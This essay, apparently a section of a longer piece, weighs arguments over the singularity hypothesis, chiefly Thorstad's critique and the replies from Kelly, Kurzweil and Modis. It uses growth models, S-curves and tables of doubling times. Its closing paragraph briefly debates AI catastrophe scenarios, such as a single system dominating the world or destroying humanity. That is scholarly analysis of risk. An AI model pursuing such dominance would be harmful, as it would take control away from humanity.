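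Defining the singularity without reference to infinity can achieve much of what renaming it would. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) keeps the word but defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad rejects the hypothesis because he thinks it rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported. Since his definition contains no infinite quantity, a proponent can't answer him by saying that "singularity" was only a metaphor.

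## Objections that still apply to finite growth

To become a thousand times more capable than people within ten years of matching them, machines would have to double their capability about once a year on average. Some defenders of the singularity claim no more than this. Thorstad cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at a machine a hundred to a thousand times above the human level. To reject this forecast, a critic needs an objection that applies to large but finite growth.

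### An exponential has no special date

In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay from 2006 that he has since reposted, Kevin Kelly argues that the singularity is an illusion of perspective. On an ordinary graph, an exponential seems to shoot upwards just before the graph ends, so the moment when it appears to become infinite is always "just about now". Kelly says that if Benjamin Franklin had charted progress in 1800, he would have thought the singularity was happening then. (Franklin died in 1790, but the point stands.)

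Kelly includes charts by Philip Winston that extend one curve ten years at a time. The table does the same for a quantity that doubles every year, with each graph scaled so that its last point reaches the top of the page.

| Last year on the graph | Height of the 2030 point | Height of the 2040 point | Height of the 2050 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100% | | |
| 2040 | 0.1% | 100% | |
| 2050 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 100% |

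The year 2030 looks like the moment of take-off on the first graph but is indistinguishable from zero on the second. Since 2^(t + 10) = 1,024 × 2^t, moving ten years along this curve has the same effect as changing the vertical scale by a factor of 1,024, so without axis labels nobody could tell which decade the graph showed.

Kelly's argument refutes the idea that the shape of an exponential, which stays finite, shows when the singularity will come. It doesn't apply to the literal reading, because a hyperbola such as 1/(T − t) goes to infinity at the same date T however we draw it.

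In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil based the date on a threshold instead of the curve's shape. He estimated that reproducing the functions of a human brain takes between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every year, that hundredfold uncertainty moves the date by less than seven years.

But a threshold gives a single date only if there is just one threshold. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic long before they surpassed them at chess, and a machine could surpass them at chess long before it could run a laboratory. Kurzweil ends his reply by agreeing with Kelly that the singularity "is not a discrete event". This is a concession about the word, which suggests a single moment, but it does not change the forecast of a thousandfold increase.

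Kelly considers another argument more important, that people can't perceive such a transition while they are living through it. He imagines a caveman who points out that he and his friends are talking, and isn't believed. Kelly expects life to seem ordinary for the next hundred years while something new develops. But this argument depends on the transition being slow. Language presumably took many generations to develop, so nobody could compare life before and after it. Someone who lived through a thousandfold change in ten years would remember what came before.

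Kelly also doubts that people are clever enough to start an intelligence explosion. A chimp is far smarter than an ant, but it can't build a mind smarter than its own. Kelly distinguishes minds that can only imagine other intelligences (Type 1), minds that can build their equals (Type 2) and minds that can build something smart enough to build something smarter still (Type 3). We assume that human minds are Type 3, but nobody has shown it. Kurzweil replies that chimps fall just short of the threshold for technology, and that people are already modelling and simulating regions of the brain. This work is some evidence that we are at least Type 2, but much weaker evidence that we are Type 3. If we are not Type 3, even a modest intelligence explosion fails.

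### Where is the ceiling?

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every exponential in nature turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve. Modis, a physicist and forecaster, uses the logistic curve, in which growth is proportional both to what the process has already achieved and to what remains:

X = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))).

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when X reaches half of it, and a sets the steepness.

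A ceiling on growth rules out a thousandfold increase only if that ceiling is less than a thousand times the present level, so Modis has to show that the ceiling is low.

Modis first asks when an S-curve visibly departs from the exponential it resembles early on. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds it by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13 per cent of the ceiling the gap is 15 per cent, which Modis thinks most readers will find significant. So if a trend still looks exponential, its ceiling is probably at least seven times the present level. This is only a minimum, because data that show no bend would also fit a ceiling a trillion times higher.

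Modis uses an analogy to estimate the most that a trend can still grow. Rabbits can easily destroy a tree seedling that is less than a tenth of its final height, and he claims that no growth process can seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size. In his example of American oil, cars had replaced almost all horses by the early 1930s, when cumulative production was at 7 per cent of its ceiling, so the ceiling was about 14 times that amount. He concludes that trends that already matter, such as those in computing, can grow by at most about the same factor.

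The analogy is the weak point of the argument. Whether a technology affects society now depends on what it can do now, and it is hard to see why that should limit what it will do later. Modis's ceilings also seem to have been too low. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's Poulson processor, his latest data point, had about 3 billion, which implies a ceiling of at most about 25 billion. Thorstad gives 114 billion for the best circuits of 2022, though the comparison is rough because Modis's curve covers only Intel's processors. Modis also thought that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, though he allowed for a later wave of growth in poorer countries. More than 90 per cent of Americans are now online.

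Modis's method did better with AIDS. He fitted a curve to American data up to 1988 that put the ceiling at 2.3 per cent of all deaths, and later figures agreed. But the epidemic was then only about seven years from its peak. Estimates can differ widely when the ceiling is further away, as his two fits to world population show. The fit to data from 1900 to 2009 levels off on a chart that stops at 10 billion people. The fit to data since the time of Christ gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent either way. Even the low end of that range is more than 40 times 10 billion.

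Modis explains that one S-curve can follow another, so population might stabilise and later start growing again. In a response printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil similarly writes that each computing technology levels off but the next one, such as three-dimensional chips, continues the exponential growth. Modis argues in the chapter that the whole series must itself follow a larger S-curve, and that the smaller curves get shorter near the end of the larger one. A worker who sees the names on computer boxes changing three times as often as before could therefore infer that the technology is 87 per cent exhausted, whereas Kurzweil would take the same change as a sign of acceleration.

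Kurzweil estimates that computing can still improve by a factor of trillions before it reaches physical limits. Modis expects people to stop wanting more computing power long before then, and thinks Kurzweil's ultimate figure of 10^50 calculations per second is too high by at least 25 orders of magnitude. Yet 10^25 is a billion times Kurzweil's higher estimate for the human brain. This figure doesn't exclude a thousandfold increase, though Modis could reply that the true limit may be lower still.

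Vinge, who also commented on the chapter, asked what level of computing and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. This is a better question than whether growth is logistic, because an S-curve could flatten before or after reaching that level.

Modis also offers a test based on his list of cosmic milestones, which Kurzweil had used in his book. He assumes that the change each milestone brings is inversely proportional to the wait for the next one. His exponential fit predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, whereas his logistic fit predicted the next in 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update with twenty more years of data, Modis reports that the milestones predicted by the exponential fit never appeared, and he takes this as confirmation that there is no need for a singularity.

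But that fit is exponential only as a function of milestone number. In calendar time, each gap between milestones is roughly half the previous one, so infinitely many milestones would have occurred by about 2022, as Modis noted. His test therefore counts against a finite-time singularity, which almost nobody expected, and is much less informative about growth with a constant doubling time. He also suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, which many proponents of a singularity would accept.

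### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad disputes the reasons for expecting the growth, so his objection doesn't depend on the growth having a ceiling. He rejects the hypothesis that there will be "a sustained period of accelerating growth in the general intelligence of artificial agents". Under this hypothesis, the growth may be exponential or hyperbolic, and it has to continue until machines vastly more intelligent than humans control humanity's future.

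He calls hyperbolic growth the most common model and an extremely strong assumption. But none of his five reasons for doubt depends on growth becoming infinite, and he says they don't show that the hypothesis is physically impossible. The first reason is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The more surprising a forecast is, the more evidence it needs, and a thousandfold rise in ten years is surprising enough for this objection to apply.

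He also cites physical constraints. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy goes through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These problems threaten the present way of making chips, but they don't show how much improvement could still come from different hardware or better software, so we still don't know where the ceiling is.

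Bottlenecks are a more damaging objection. If we can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. A year-long research project made a thousand times faster would have to finish in less than nine hours, including every delivery, experiment and wait for a new machine. Researchers might find ways to redesign the project around its slow parts, but a proponent who claims a thousandfold speed-up has to explain how.

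Thorstad's most radical argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, or 25 doublings, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling added one unit of intelligence, those 50 years would have added 25 units, and another 250 would take five centuries at the same pace.

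If this is right, a forecast of a thousandfold increase in intelligence is hopeless. But the result depends on the units, as it did with Felten's chess ratings. Thorstad invites defenders to supply a measure of performance that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, which came out after his article, is a candidate, though it measures the length of tasks rather than intelligence. His objection at least shows that anyone who predicts a machine "a thousand times more capable" needs to say what it will be a thousand times better at.

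### Diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion

Thorstad's remaining reason is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep transistor counts doubling every two years rose eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problem, not the researcher.

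One response to the article was that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth even with strongly diminishing returns, if AI can do most economically useful work and people can turn output into more AI workers. In the chip figures, an eighteen-fold rise in research over 43 years means that each doubling took about 14.4 per cent more research than the one before. Those doublings did not supply the extra human researchers, but if machines did the research, each doubling might also add to the number or quality of the researchers, which could offset the diminishing returns.

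Suppose machines take over the research, the first doubling takes two years, and each later doubling needs 14.4 per cent more research than the one before. The time for a thousandfold increase then depends on how much research effort each doubling adds.

| Research effort added by each doubling | Time for a thousandfold increase | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.66 years | 4.67 years |
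| 50% | 7.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 14.4% | 20 years | never |
| 10% | 24 years | never |
| None | 39 years | never |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in every row, yet the first two rows reach infinity. As in Jones's equation with AI researchers, the outcome depends on whether the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty. These results depend on the feedback never changing, so the infinities are no more realistic than any others. The second column is more useful for a finite forecast, and its values range from under five years to nearly forty.

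Thorstad's side replied that the article presents diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, not a decisive one, and that an argument would have to be strong enough to overcome it. They also pointed out that the article is about machine intelligence, not the economy. This is fair, but it makes the objection weaker than it first appears, because we can no longer use "ideas get harder to find" to tell which row of the table applies.

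Thorstad also considers Chalmers's example of Turing weak evidence for strong feedback, because it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer, so intelligence differs from the ability to design machines.

He criticises Bostrom for assuming that a constant amount of effort had kept computers improving, when the effort had in fact risen eighteen-fold. The criticism is correct, but transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so the effort needed to add each transistor still fell enormously. If we treat transistor count as a measure of intelligence, as Bostrom's model in effect does, the correction lowers the exponent from 2 to about 1.8, and growth still becomes infinite in finite time.

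Thorstad's claim about intelligence and computing is a stronger objection. If the machines' research ability started at 1 and rose by one unit with each doubling of hardware, the seventh doubling would raise it by only 14.3 per cent. From then on, the difficulty would grow faster than the effort, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

### Weak and strong versions

Two defenders of the singularity hypothesis have answered Thorstad and similar critics by dividing it into weak and strong versions. They argue that the weak version is much easier to support and much harder to object to than the strong one, yet nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk abstract, describes the most extreme scenarios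 as highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could credibly bring safety-relevant changes in a short time.

The defenders assume in their model that twice as much effective computing gives roughly twice as many AI researchers, as in the top row of the table. One critic doubted this because the researchers would be copies of one another. A software company that employed only clones of its best engineer would have all her blind spots, and science depends on people who disagree. One of the defenders replied that the copies could work on different tasks and learn different things, while a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less and less talented ones. Both points seem right, but we can't tell from them how much the ten-thousandth copy would add.

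A finite claim can be precise enough to test. Another participant in the debate over Thorstad's article proposed defining a singularity as the economy growing more than tenfold within a decade. That requires average growth of about 26 per cent a year, far above any rate the world economy has reached.

Thorstad and the two defenders also disagree about how much a weaker hypothesis would matter. He thinks arguments for an AI catastrophe are harder to make without very fast growth. If powerful systems emerge slowly, people have time to react and rivals have time to catch up, so a single system is less likely to dominate the world. Less powerful systems might also be unable to destroy humanity. And if the danger is distant, safety research on today's systems may be useless for the later, dangerous ones. How much time people would have to react depends on how long the growth takes, which in the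 table could be five or thirty-nine years.
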